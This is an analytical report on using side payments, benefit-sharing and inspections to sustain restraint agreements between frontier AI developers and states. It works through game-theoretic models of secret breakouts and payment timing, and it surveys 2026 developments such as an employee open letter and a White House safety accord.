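# Benefit-sharing and side payments as a way to sustain restraint in AI development

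## What it means to pay for AI restraint

Paying for AI restraint means giving a company or a state something of value in return for not building more capable AI. This is called a side payment, and it may be money, access to AI systems, computing hardware or a say in decisions. People who propose side payments worry that the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the research that extends them, may advance faster than anyone's ability to keep the systems safe. They think the leading companies and countries would do better to slow down together. A restraint agreement is an agreement to slow the growth of AI capability or stop it at a set level, and a pause is its strictest form.

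Suppose two developers, A and B, have models that are about equally strong. The models already speed up work in chemistry and medicine, and the managers of both firms suspect that much stronger ones would be hard to control, so they agree to stop where they are. Each firm may keep using and selling its held model, which is any model at or below the agreed level, but neither will train anything stronger. Months later, A's managers notice that they could disguise a large training run as ordinary work and produce a system that B cannot match. That system might take most of the market. It might also do AI research, which would keep widening A's lead. Such a move is a breakout, which means breaking a restraint agreement, usually in secret, to gain a lead.

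B's managers can make the same calculation, and they know that A's managers can. A firm with no wish to dominate anyone may therefore break the agreement for fear of coming second. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the real companies as being in this position, where everyone may be safer if all slow down together but any company that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. The AI race may not fit that description. A developer who believed that stronger models could kill everyone would prefer to keep the agreement as long as the other side did, and would mainly need assurance that the other side was complying, while a developer who saw only a very large prize would need a reason to give it up.

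There are three ways to encourage A to stay in the agreement. The first is to make compliance worth more, so that A has more to lose by leaving. The second is to make winning worth less. The third is to make a breakout more likely to be detected and more heavily penalized, through inspections, chip monitoring, fines and sanctions. Side payments work in the first two ways.

Suppose a fund pays A a yearly sum for as long as inspectors find no forbidden training. Compliance is then worth more to A. Suppose instead that A and B had both promised, before either had a lead, to hand over most of any enormous profits, partly to each other. A breakout would then bring A less and do B less harm. If B's managers expect to live tolerably well in a world where A wins, they have less reason to cheat first out of fear.

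Neither kind of payment removes the need for inspectors. If nobody can detect a breakout, A collects the yearly sum whether or not it keeps the agreement, so the money gives it no reason to comply. Secrecy is less of a problem for a promise to share winnings, since a victory big enough to matter would be hard to hide, but the winner could be strong enough to refuse to pay.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic had laid out, in a leaked prospectus, a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. These valuations are poor measures of what a breakout would be worth, because they combine income from existing models, which a restraint agreement could leave untouched, with investors' hopes for stronger ones. But they suggest that a payment the size of an ordinary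 research grant would persuade few developers to accept restraint.

### What one party can give another

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts possible transfers into development resources, access to advanced AI systems, and financial proceeds. It defines benefit-sharing between countries as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. The classification also applies well to restraint agreements, though it was not designed for them.

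Development resources are the inputs to AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about how to train models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of the longer report of that name, gives the example of a shared pool of computing power modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory where several states pool their resources. Development resources are the most awkward benefit to hand over under a restraint agreement. Chips that run a held model can often help to train a stronger one, so sharing them may equip the recipient for a breakout. On the other hand, spreading key resources could slow progress at the frontier, which Clare and colleagues counted as a drawback but the parties to a restraint agreement would not.

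Access means use of the finished systems. A provider can sell it cheaply in poorer countries, a government can finance the export of its companies' products, or a developer can publish a model for anyone to download. The form of access greatly affects its usefulness as a side payment. Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the provider's machines. The provider can close that connection as soon as a customer breaks a promise, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

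Financial proceeds are a share of company profits or of the tax revenue from AI. They could take the form of cash, equity in AI companies, or dividends from a global fund that buys such equity. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose, as Clare and colleagues noted, but no part in deciding how AI develops. That may be a serious problem for a government that has given up its own frontier programme, because its security would then depend on another state's decisions. It might reasonably ask for a vote on which systems to train and how to use them. Such a vote can also be a side payment, though it falls outside the three categories. The giver will be slower to offer a vote than a modest sum of money, because a vote shifts power to the recipient.

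### Aid and payment

The same transfer can be a gift or part of a trade. A government might subsidise medical AI for hospitals in a poor country because it wants the patients to get well, whatever the recipient's policy on AI. That subsidy is development aid. It becomes a side payment only when the recipient gets it for holding back on AI development and loses it for going ahead.

Dennis and colleagues found three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. Some want faster and more inclusive growth in low- and middle-income countries. Some want those countries to have the means to build and steer their own technology. Others have geopolitical aims. Conditional sharing falls in this third group, since a leading state could tie access to compliance with safety protocols. In their summary, Clare and colleagues added that sharing might ease a race by making losing look less bad, the effect on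 developer B described above.

Most of the existing case for benefit-sharing concerns countries that could not break out if they tried. The report's list of states at the frontier, as of January 2025, consisted mainly of the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. A payment for restraint has to reach parties like these, and they are mostly rich. Countries further behind still matter to an agreement, because partnerships with them could help enforce export controls, and a ban on large training runs is weaker if there is a convenient place to carry them out. But a fund that greatly helps poor countries may not change the incentives of the two or three parties most able to cheat.

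Unlike a gift, a conditional benefit works only if the giver can withhold it, which is doubtful for much of today's AI. Clare and colleagues pointed out that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models were falling fast. Access that anyone can get on the open market is a weak reward. Where the giver can withhold the benefit, the recipient has become dependent, which is why Clare and colleagues listed coercion among the dangers of benefit-sharing. They also observed that a frontier state might see this dependence as a positive feature. A restraint agreement relies on some dependence, so the practical question is whether both sides depend on each other or only one does.

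Following safety protocols is also different from showing restraint. A company could test every model, report every fault and satisfy every auditor while still building the next system as fast as it could. A payment tied to the protocols would buy safer conduct, which may be well worth having, but it would not slow development.

### From a moral principle to a bargain

Proposals to share the gains from AI came before proposals to trade them for restraint. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle: people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Under this principle, whoever developed superintelligence would have to share the benefits with everyone else, including those who had raced to build it first. Bostrom suggested that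 a company could follow the principle by adopting a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away profits above some very high level.

Companies adopted the language of the common good early. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, as Dennis and colleagues note. By 2024, a UN advisory body was arguing for benefit-sharing to support development and self-determination, while people close to Donald Trump favoured spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. The 2025 report lists these aims together and includes conditional access among them. Some later proposals, including the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), make restraint itself part of the deal. They have a precedent in Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for peaceful use.

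### Restraint at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no agreement binds the frontier companies to restraint, though many of their staff want the means to make one. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted it with 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capability could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

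Who signed the letter mattered more than how many did. thezvi quoted a tally that put the signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of the staff at Google and its laboratory DeepMind, using LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. This is fair evidence that people at the top of rival firms see the problem of developers A and B as their own, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to solve it, since the letter committed them to nothing.

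The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a version of "pacing" in which officials first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to running existing models, building applications on them, or researching safety and society's defences. The company could still earn money by using its hardware to serve existing models to customers instead of training a successor, which lowers the cost of restraint and so the payment needed to cover it. IFP expected that AI under such a regime might still improve much faster than it does now.

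The American government chose a milder approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

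The signatories agreed on four layers of control over frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against models breaking into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
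- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers limits capability or speed, and none ties payment to compliance. The external auditors might eventually be useful to a restraint agreement, since people who can see a company's training runs are well placed to notice a breakout. Under the accord, however, their job is to judge whether safety controls work, so a company that doubled the pace of its research would pass if its controls were excellent.

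The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, and the text leaves room for later laws. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Stan lists SpaceX where the September reports had listed xAI. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same day. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

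## How a payment changes the choice to keep or break an agreement

A country that secretly resumes AI development during a pause is gambling on when inspectors will find out. If they find the programme early, its rival starts racing again and the country has lost the pause for very little gain, but if they find it late, the country may already be ahead. The economist Gan (2026) quantifies this gamble in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a game between a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both have agreed to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. Gan's game includes no transfers between the countries. The side payments discussed below are this report's own extension, calculated from Gan's figures.

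### The four outcomes

Each of the two countries either pauses or advances, so each has four possible payoffs. A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. Gan gives a country 1 unit for surviving, whoever is in charge, and another 4 units, written as Z, for full strategic control. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 units and pausing costs 0.2.

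- C, cooperation, when both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T, an unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R, a contested race, when both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S, waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

With these numbers, the countries are in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), yet both would rather pause together than race. Gan chose the numbers for illustration and wrote that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The game's dates and payments therefore help show which quantities trade off against each other, and how strongly, but they are not forecasts.

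Real countries may not be in this dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries that either pause or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and varies the cost of losing control of AI relative to the benefit of winning safely. If both countries think the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is rational for both and neither needs to be paid. In other cases, they mainly need assurance about each other, and better inspections would probably help more than money. In still others, the frontrunner prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A payment to the laggard seems most natural in these cases. Gan's payoffs describe the harder situation in which both would race.

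When both countries are keeping a pause, the danger of catastrophe is a reason not to break out, because breaking out increases it (from 10 to 20 percent in Gan's numbers). Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. Tan argues that if a disaster would ruin both countries whoever caused it, the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it does not affect the choice. But Tan's countries are already racing, and each expects the other to go ahead regardless, so the argument is more useful for predicting what happens after an agreement collapses than whether it will collapse.

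### What it takes to deter a breakout

In Gan's game, inspectors find a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding is useful to the rival only within a response window of w months, and the chance of a finding in that window is 1 − e^(−mw). If inspectors find the programme in that time, the rival restarts its own and the breaker gets R instead of T. The threat to restart is credible because the rival gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

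A country complies if the payoff from compliance (C) is at least as good as the average payoff from cheating. Compared with a contested race (R), a successful breakout (T) is worth an extra 2.2 and compliance an extra 1.5. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if its chance of success is above 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so inspectors need to catch 32 percent of breakouts in time to deter it. Gan expresses the temptation to cheat as ln((T − R)/(C − R)), which is 0.383 here, and divides it by the window, w, to get the rate of monitoring needed for deterrence. With a window of 12 months, that rate is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

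This is a low standard, because a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed about two times in three. To catch nine in ten breakouts in the same period, the inspectors would have to be six times as productive.

Monitoring has a price as well. Each country pays 27 units for every unit of m, and will not spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the most it will fund is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter both countries is no more than either will pay for:

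ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w ≤ (C − R) / 27

At the start of the pause, the left side is 0.0319 and the right side is 0.0556, so the inequality holds by 0.0237. The price covers only resources. A government may also worry that inspectors will learn its military secrets, but Gan does not include this in the price.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to race, its best reply is still to race, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with the inspectors in place. Adding a payment that depends on both countries complying does not change this, because a country that expects its rival to race does not expect to be paid.

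### Why the agreement has a clock

During a pause, the capability gap between the countries stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows more slowly because of diminishing returns, doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 has far more hardware than one that starts in month 1, and it takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

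The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and to 5.74 after two. As it falls, deterring the follower takes more monitoring, but the most that both countries will fund stays at 0.0556 findings a month. That is just enough at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. By month 24, deterrence needs 0.0667 findings a month. The monitoring both countries will fund would then catch about 27 percent of breakouts in time, below the 32 percent needed for deterrence.

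Spending on better inspection technology would do much to sustain cooperation. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, cooperation could last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. Cooperation would also end early, at month 10.9, if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

The growth of compute matters about as much as the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months, the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Recent data suggest slower growth and a later date. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubled about every nine months. That figure measures new sales, and the installed stock would settle at the same growth rate only if sales kept growing at that pace. In Gan's formula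 for two equal countries, where a breakout becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress, changing the doubling time from six months to nine moves the last date from month 12.4 to about month 17. A pause might also slow the growth of compute further by discouraging companies from buying chips, an effect Gan does not model.

The follower's window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack before the other recovered. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out all 36 months would still lose the race, because the leader would restart and reach the top level of capability first, at month 39.6.

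### Adding a side payment

Suppose that at month 24, when Gan's agreement has stopped working, the leader promises to pay the follower an amount b at the end of the review period, once inspectors have confirmed that both countries complied. Cooperation is now worth 2.5 + b to the follower and 2.5 − b to the leader. The payoffs from breakout and racing don't change, because the leader pays nothing if either country breaks out.

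If the leader pays the follower b = 0.2, a twentieth of what full control is worth in the game, the follower's gain from cooperating rises from 1.5 to 1.7. Its temptation falls to ln(2.2/1.7), or 0.258, and the monitoring needed to deter it falls from 0.0667 to 0.0449 findings a month. The leader's gain falls to 1.3, so it will fund at most 1.3/27, or 0.0481, findings a month. That is more than the monitoring needed, so the agreement holds again.

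The table gives the same calculation for other payments, with the leader's window fixed at 12 months, as in Gan, and the follower's at 5.74 months. All monitoring figures are in findings per month.

| Payment b | Needed to deter the follower | Needed to deter the leader | Most that both will fund | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0667 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.0555 | 0.0377 | 0.0519 | No |
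| 0.2 | 0.0449 | 0.0438 | 0.0481 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.0350 | 0.0505 | 0.0444 | No |

The payment sustains the agreement only if it is between about 0.15 and 0.24. A smaller payment leaves the follower with too strong an incentive to cheat. A larger one gives the leader too strong an incentive to break out, because each unit it pays makes the agreement worth less to it while the gain from breaking out stays the same. Even within this range, the leader benefits little. With b = 0.2, and after paying for the inspectors, it is only 0.09 better off than in a race.

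Judging by Gan's catch-up times, a payment of 0.2 would keep cooperation workable until about month 26, rather than month 18.9, and the largest workable payment would keep it workable until somewhere between months 27 and 28. But Gan reached month 25.5 without any payment, by having the follower match the leader's safety research under inspection. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which makes both countries value the agreement more without making either more tempted to leave it. Negotiators who can find an improvement of this kind should probably use it before turning to payments.

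### When the money arrives

The result depends on the leader paying late. If the leader pays in instalments instead, a follower that breaks the agreement goes on collecting them until somebody catches it cheating. A successful breakout is then worth 3.2 + b, because the follower gets both the prize and the money. With b = 0.2, the monitoring needed to deter the follower is ln(2.4/1.7)/5.74, or 0.0601. The countries will still fund only 0.0481, so the agreement fails.

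No payment of this kind works at month 24, however large the instalments, because the leader's refusal to fund extra monitoring always cancels the small reduction in the follower's temptation. The 0.0601 estimate is also generous, since it assumes that a follower caught cheating gives back everything it has received.

Paying the whole sum at the signing is worse still. The follower has the money whether it complies, cheats successfully or gets caught, so the payment doesn't affect its decision, and the monitoring needed to deter it goes back to 0.0667. Meanwhile, the leader has less to gain from the agreement and will fund less inspection. Here a signing bonus leaves the countries further from a workable agreement than no payment at all. It could still help persuade a reluctant country to join, provided something else keeps that country in the agreement afterwards.

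Late payment can also help when inspectors miss a secret programme while it is running, because a successful breakout may have become obvious by the time the payment is due, and the payment can then be withheld. A follower whose programme was still secret on that day would be paid, so the review period has to be long enough for a breakout to become obvious.

If payment comes late, the follower has to trust the leader to pay. A deposit would help with that, and would also keep the payment from adding to the leader's temptation to cheat. The leader places b with a third party at the start, and the third party gives it to the follower if the follower complies, even if the leader has already broken out. Because the leader can no longer save the money by cheating, the monitoring needed to deter it stays at 0.0319. At month 24, the workable range then widens from 0.15–0.24 to 0.15–0.64. A deposit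 of 0.35 would sustain the agreement to month 31.8, the last date to which Gan's game applies. In these examples, the best arrangement is for the payer to hand over the money early and the recipient to get it late.

The form of a payment matters as well as its timing. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) compared rewards with punishments in a race where developers choose between safe and unsafe work. A developer could reward a safe rival by speeding it up, or punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, with the reward also slowing the developer that gave it. They found that rewards could keep developers safe while also quickening development, whereas punishment sometimes held back innovation too much. Rewards of this kind may suit an agreement on safety standards, but in a pause even a small speed-up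 can cancel the payment's effect. In the month-24 example with b = 0.2, the agreement holds only if the follower's window is at least 5.35 months. The actual window is 5.74 months, so help that let the follower catch up two weeks sooner would break the agreement.

### Who should pay whom

The payments above run from the leader to the follower because the leader can become somewhat more tempted and still be deterred. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months throughout, which makes the leader much easier to deter than the follower at month 24. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a leader's secret programme would benefit from growing compute too. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, Gan calculates that its window at month 24 is only 3.86 months. Deterring it would then take 0.0992 findings a month even before it made any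 payment. Both countries would need more monitoring than they will fund, and a transfer in either direction would reduce one country's temptation but increase the other's.

Even on the more forgiving assumption that a leader's breakout must cover the whole 18-month development period to be decisive, its window at month 24 is 6.52 months, already less than the 6.89 months it needs. A payment to the follower therefore cannot preserve the agreement on that date either.

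A transfer between the parties thus moves slack from one to the other without creating any. It also helps little when the follower has nearly as much hardware as the leader. Gan finds that, on the first day of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months. Without a deposit, no payment from the leader would make up for such a short window.

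Payments work much better when one country gains less from the agreement than the other. Suppose the leader expects 55 percent of the control and the follower 45 percent, whether in a contested race or under the agreement. The follower's gain from cooperating is then 1.44 and the leader's is 1.56, and Gan's last workable date falls to month 10.8. At month 12, a payment of only 0.06 from leader to follower gives each a gain of 1.5. The monitoring needed to deter the follower drops from 0.0554 to 0.0507, and the amount that both will fund rises from 0.0533 to 0.0556. The payment has both effects because the follower was less willing than the leader to pay for inspectors and more tempted to cheat. Negotiators deciding where a modest payment would be most effective might look for the party that gains least from the agreement.

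The parties would also need to agree on the payment together. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which players can make binding offers to pay each other based on their actions. In one example, two people decide whether to contribute to a shared good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both will contribute, which seems to resolve the dilemma.

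But neither would want to leave the offers like that, because once one has promised to pay 2, the other can do better by offering slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. The person who receives this offer now finds it just worth contributing, while the one who made it does not contribute and ends up with nearly 3 instead of 2.

In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a leader that pays the follower to pause while continuing its own programme. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, the problem arises because each player designs its own offer. Bad faith and poor information can't explain it, since contracts are fully binding and all players know each other's payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie expected outside adjudicators, bonds and limits on the permitted contracts to emerge in such situations. For a pause, it seems safest to put the payment and both countries' obligations into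 a single text that neither can change alone.

### How the price grows with the value of control

All the payments so far have been small because control is worth only 4 units. A government might value dominance, or freedom from someone else's dominance, far more than that. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the gap between breaking out and cooperating is

T − C = 0.8 × (1 + Z) − 0.8 − 0.9 × (1 + Z/2) + 0.2 = 0.35Z − 0.7

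If Z, the value of control, is below 2, a breakout is worth less than cooperation and no payment is needed. At Z = 4, a breakout is worth 0.7 more than cooperation. At Z = 40, it is worth 13.3 more, so a tenfold increase in Z makes the gap 19 times as large.

A payment would have to cover the whole gap if a breaker who was discovered would lose only the payment. This could happen if the rival were too frightened of a race to restart one. In the development scenario that Gan uses for the physical side of the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Facing that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A conditional payment is one of the few things that could still influence the follower in those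 months, but it would have to be large. If both countries needed the full gap, they could not supply it to each other, and an outside party would have to provide 1.4 units at Z = 4 and 26.6 at Z = 40.

When the threat to restart is credible, a high Z is less damaging than the gap suggests. The gain from cooperating also grows with Z, because a contested race puts each country's share of control at risk along with everything else. At Z = 40 this gain is 6.9, and the countries would fund up to 0.256 findings a month, more than the 0.187 needed to deter the follower at month 24. If Gan's 12-month window for the leader is right, the agreement would hold on that date with no side payment, even though it fails at Z = 4. This result follows from the assumptions that monitoring costs the same however much the parties care about winning, and that governments will spend any amount up to the value of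 what they gain.

It also requires much better inspectors. At Z = 40 they must catch 66 percent of breakouts in time instead of 32 percent, which may be impossible on any budget if a breakout needs only small, well-hidden data centres. If the inspectors could still catch only 32 percent, each country would need a payment of about 6.9 to stay in the agreement. That is roughly everything a country gains from cooperating, so neither could pay the other that much and still prefer the agreement to a race.

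Tan proposes sharing the prize to stabilize an agreement when inspections have slowed the race but each side is still tempted to break out near the end. In Gan's terms, a promise that any winner will share would lower T for both countries, while the payments calculated here raise C for one country at the other's expense.

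## When a share of the gains is worth as much as winning

In Gan's game, control of AI is a fixed quantity, so one country's gain is the other's loss. Wealth can grow, however, and advanced AI might create far more of it than exists now. Half of a very large total could then satisfy a company or a country almost as well as the whole, leaving little reason to gamble on taking everything. If so, an affordable payment could outweigh the prize for breaking out, though this depends on what the parties want the prize for.

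### Why a larger total makes sharing cheaper

Most people value extra wealth less the more they already have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied this to the resources a superintelligence could make available, which may include more than one empty galaxy for every person alive. He wrote that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He concluded that self-interest should generally favour a deal that guarantees everyone a share, even a tiny one.

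Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compared a small expansion of resources with a huge one. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than it began. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still has 200 times what it started with. Drexler measured utility on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. On that scale, an equal split of the thousandfold total is a gain of 6.91, and taking 90 percent raises the gain only to 7.50. Drexler added that trying to grab so much would create conflict. With these numbers, an 8 percent chance that the attempt would leave the grabber where it started would cancel the extra gain.

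The same reasoning shows when a race is worth running. Suppose that developers A and B each have 1 unit of wealth and that advanced AI will produce 100. If they race, the winner gets the 100 and the loser keeps its 1. If they share, each gets 50. With logarithmic utility, losing is worth ln 1 = 0, sharing is worth ln 50 = 3.91 and winning is worth ln 100 = 4.61. If p is A's chance of winning, racing pays only when

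p × 4.61 > 3.91

which means a chance above 85 percent. If A valued every unit equally (linear utility), racing would pay whenever 100p + (1 − p) > 50, or above about 50 percent.

The result is sensitive to how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The table repeats the calculation under four assumptions about this rate. Its last column gives the smallest guaranteed amount that a developer with an even chance of winning would accept instead of racing.

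| Value of x units | Racing beats an equal split if the chance of winning exceeds | Accepted instead of an even-odds race |
|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 49% | 50.5 units |
| √x | 67% | 30 units |
| ln x (logarithmic) | 85% | 10 units |
| 1 − 1/x (never exceeds 1) | 99% | 2 units |

The threshold also depends on the size of the gain. With logarithmic utility, it is 70 percent if AI produces 10 units and 90 percent if AI produces 1,000. Managers who expect AI to be just another large industry therefore have less reason to share than those who expect it to transform the economy. In AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later written version of his talk, Drexler argues that the prospect of abundance changes incentives only if people understand it in advance.

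A leader with better odds than 85 percent would refuse an equal split but might accept an unequal one. At 90 percent, a leader with logarithmic utility would settle for 63 units, and a follower with a 10 percent chance would settle for 1.6. That leaves about 35 units to bargain over. Both sides can also be far too confident and still reach a deal. If each believed it had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would want at least 40 units, and the 100 units would still be enough for both.

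The gains could plausibly be large enough for this. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher estimated that an advanced economy could collect about a million watts per person from sunlight on Earth. If AI became as energy-efficient as the human brain, that would power the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person. At the wages of today's skilled professionals, their work would cost about $50 billion a year per person. The estimate describes a physical limit and gives no date for reaching it, but that limit is far above a hundredfold gain.

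Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculated that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5 percent of its output would provide everyone with a basic income of $40,000 a year. They also imagined a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give the whole world an excellent quality of life. Whether such a state gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent might matter little, as long as it gave something.

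Shulman argues for cooperation more because of AI's dangers than because of the abundance it could bring. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that taking a year or more, rather than a few months, to get through the most dangerous period would be a clear win if it could avert a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. In the example of A and B, suppose racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, sharing carries none, and a catastrophe is no worse for a developer than losing. The threshold for racing then rises from 85 to 94 percent with logarithmic utility, but only from 49 to 55 percent with linear utility, so a fairly small lead could still tempt a developer with linear utility.

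The best time to agree on shares is probably before anyone has a clear lead. Bostrom and colleagues compared sharing to insurance, which appeals to people while they don't know who will need it. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, also notes the advantage of starting before anyone knows who will benefit most. Once one side is ahead, the two may be unable to agree even on what there is to share. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman described a laggard negotiating for safety standards and part of the proceeds. The laggard has little ability to assess the leader's AI independently, and the leader may be reluctant to hand over the trained system because that system is the source of its bargaining power.

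### When only relative power counts

Now suppose that A and B are governments and that each cares only about its share of their combined power. An equal split gives each 50 percent. If they race, the winner ends up with 100 units of power and the loser with 1, so the winner's share is about 99 percent. Racing is therefore better for either government whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent. This remains true even if AI multiplies power by a thousand or a million, because an equal split still gives each government 50 percent.

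There is also no surplus to divide. A government with a 70 percent chance of winning can expect 69.6 percent of the power from a race, and its rival 30.4 percent. Both would accept a split in those proportions, but neither would gain from it. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance, each wants at least 59.8 percent, and no split can satisfy both. Two developers with logarithmic utility who each thought they had a 60 percent chance would settle for 16 units each out of 100.

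Side payments do not help when rival governments care only about relative power. They value money for the power it buys, so the payer loses as much as the recipient gains. Restraint can still benefit both if it avoids a catastrophe, because a ruined government controls nothing. If a race had a 10 percent chance of ruining both, evenly matched governments would each have a 45 percent chance of winning. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 45 percent share of power, which leaves 10 percent to divide. But an equal split would fail if each believed it had more than a 56 percent chance of winning a race that ruined neither.

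This surplus may also disappear as AI becomes safer. Shulman warned that when people think the risk has fallen to 1 percent or 0.1 percent, they may round it to zero and go ahead. If a pause produced good safety research, it could remove one of the main reasons to keep pausing, while the value of getting ahead stayed the same.

Real governments presumably care about both wealth and relative power, and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about the balance. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states turn down profitable deals when a partner would profit more, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

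U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Applied to the logarithmic payoffs of A and B, a k of 1 lowers the threshold for racing from 85 to 62 percent. It also makes transfers between rivals expensive. A state that gives up one unit of payoff so that its rival can gain one loses 3 units of utility: the unit itself, and 2 more because the gap has moved against it by 2.

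Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that this fear seriously obstructs cooperation only when there are just two states and they care very little about absolute gains. When there are several states of similar strength, two that refuse to deal with each other fall behind the rest. His argument is less reassuring about AI than about trade among many countries, because the United States and China are so far ahead in AI that a deal between them is close to his exception.

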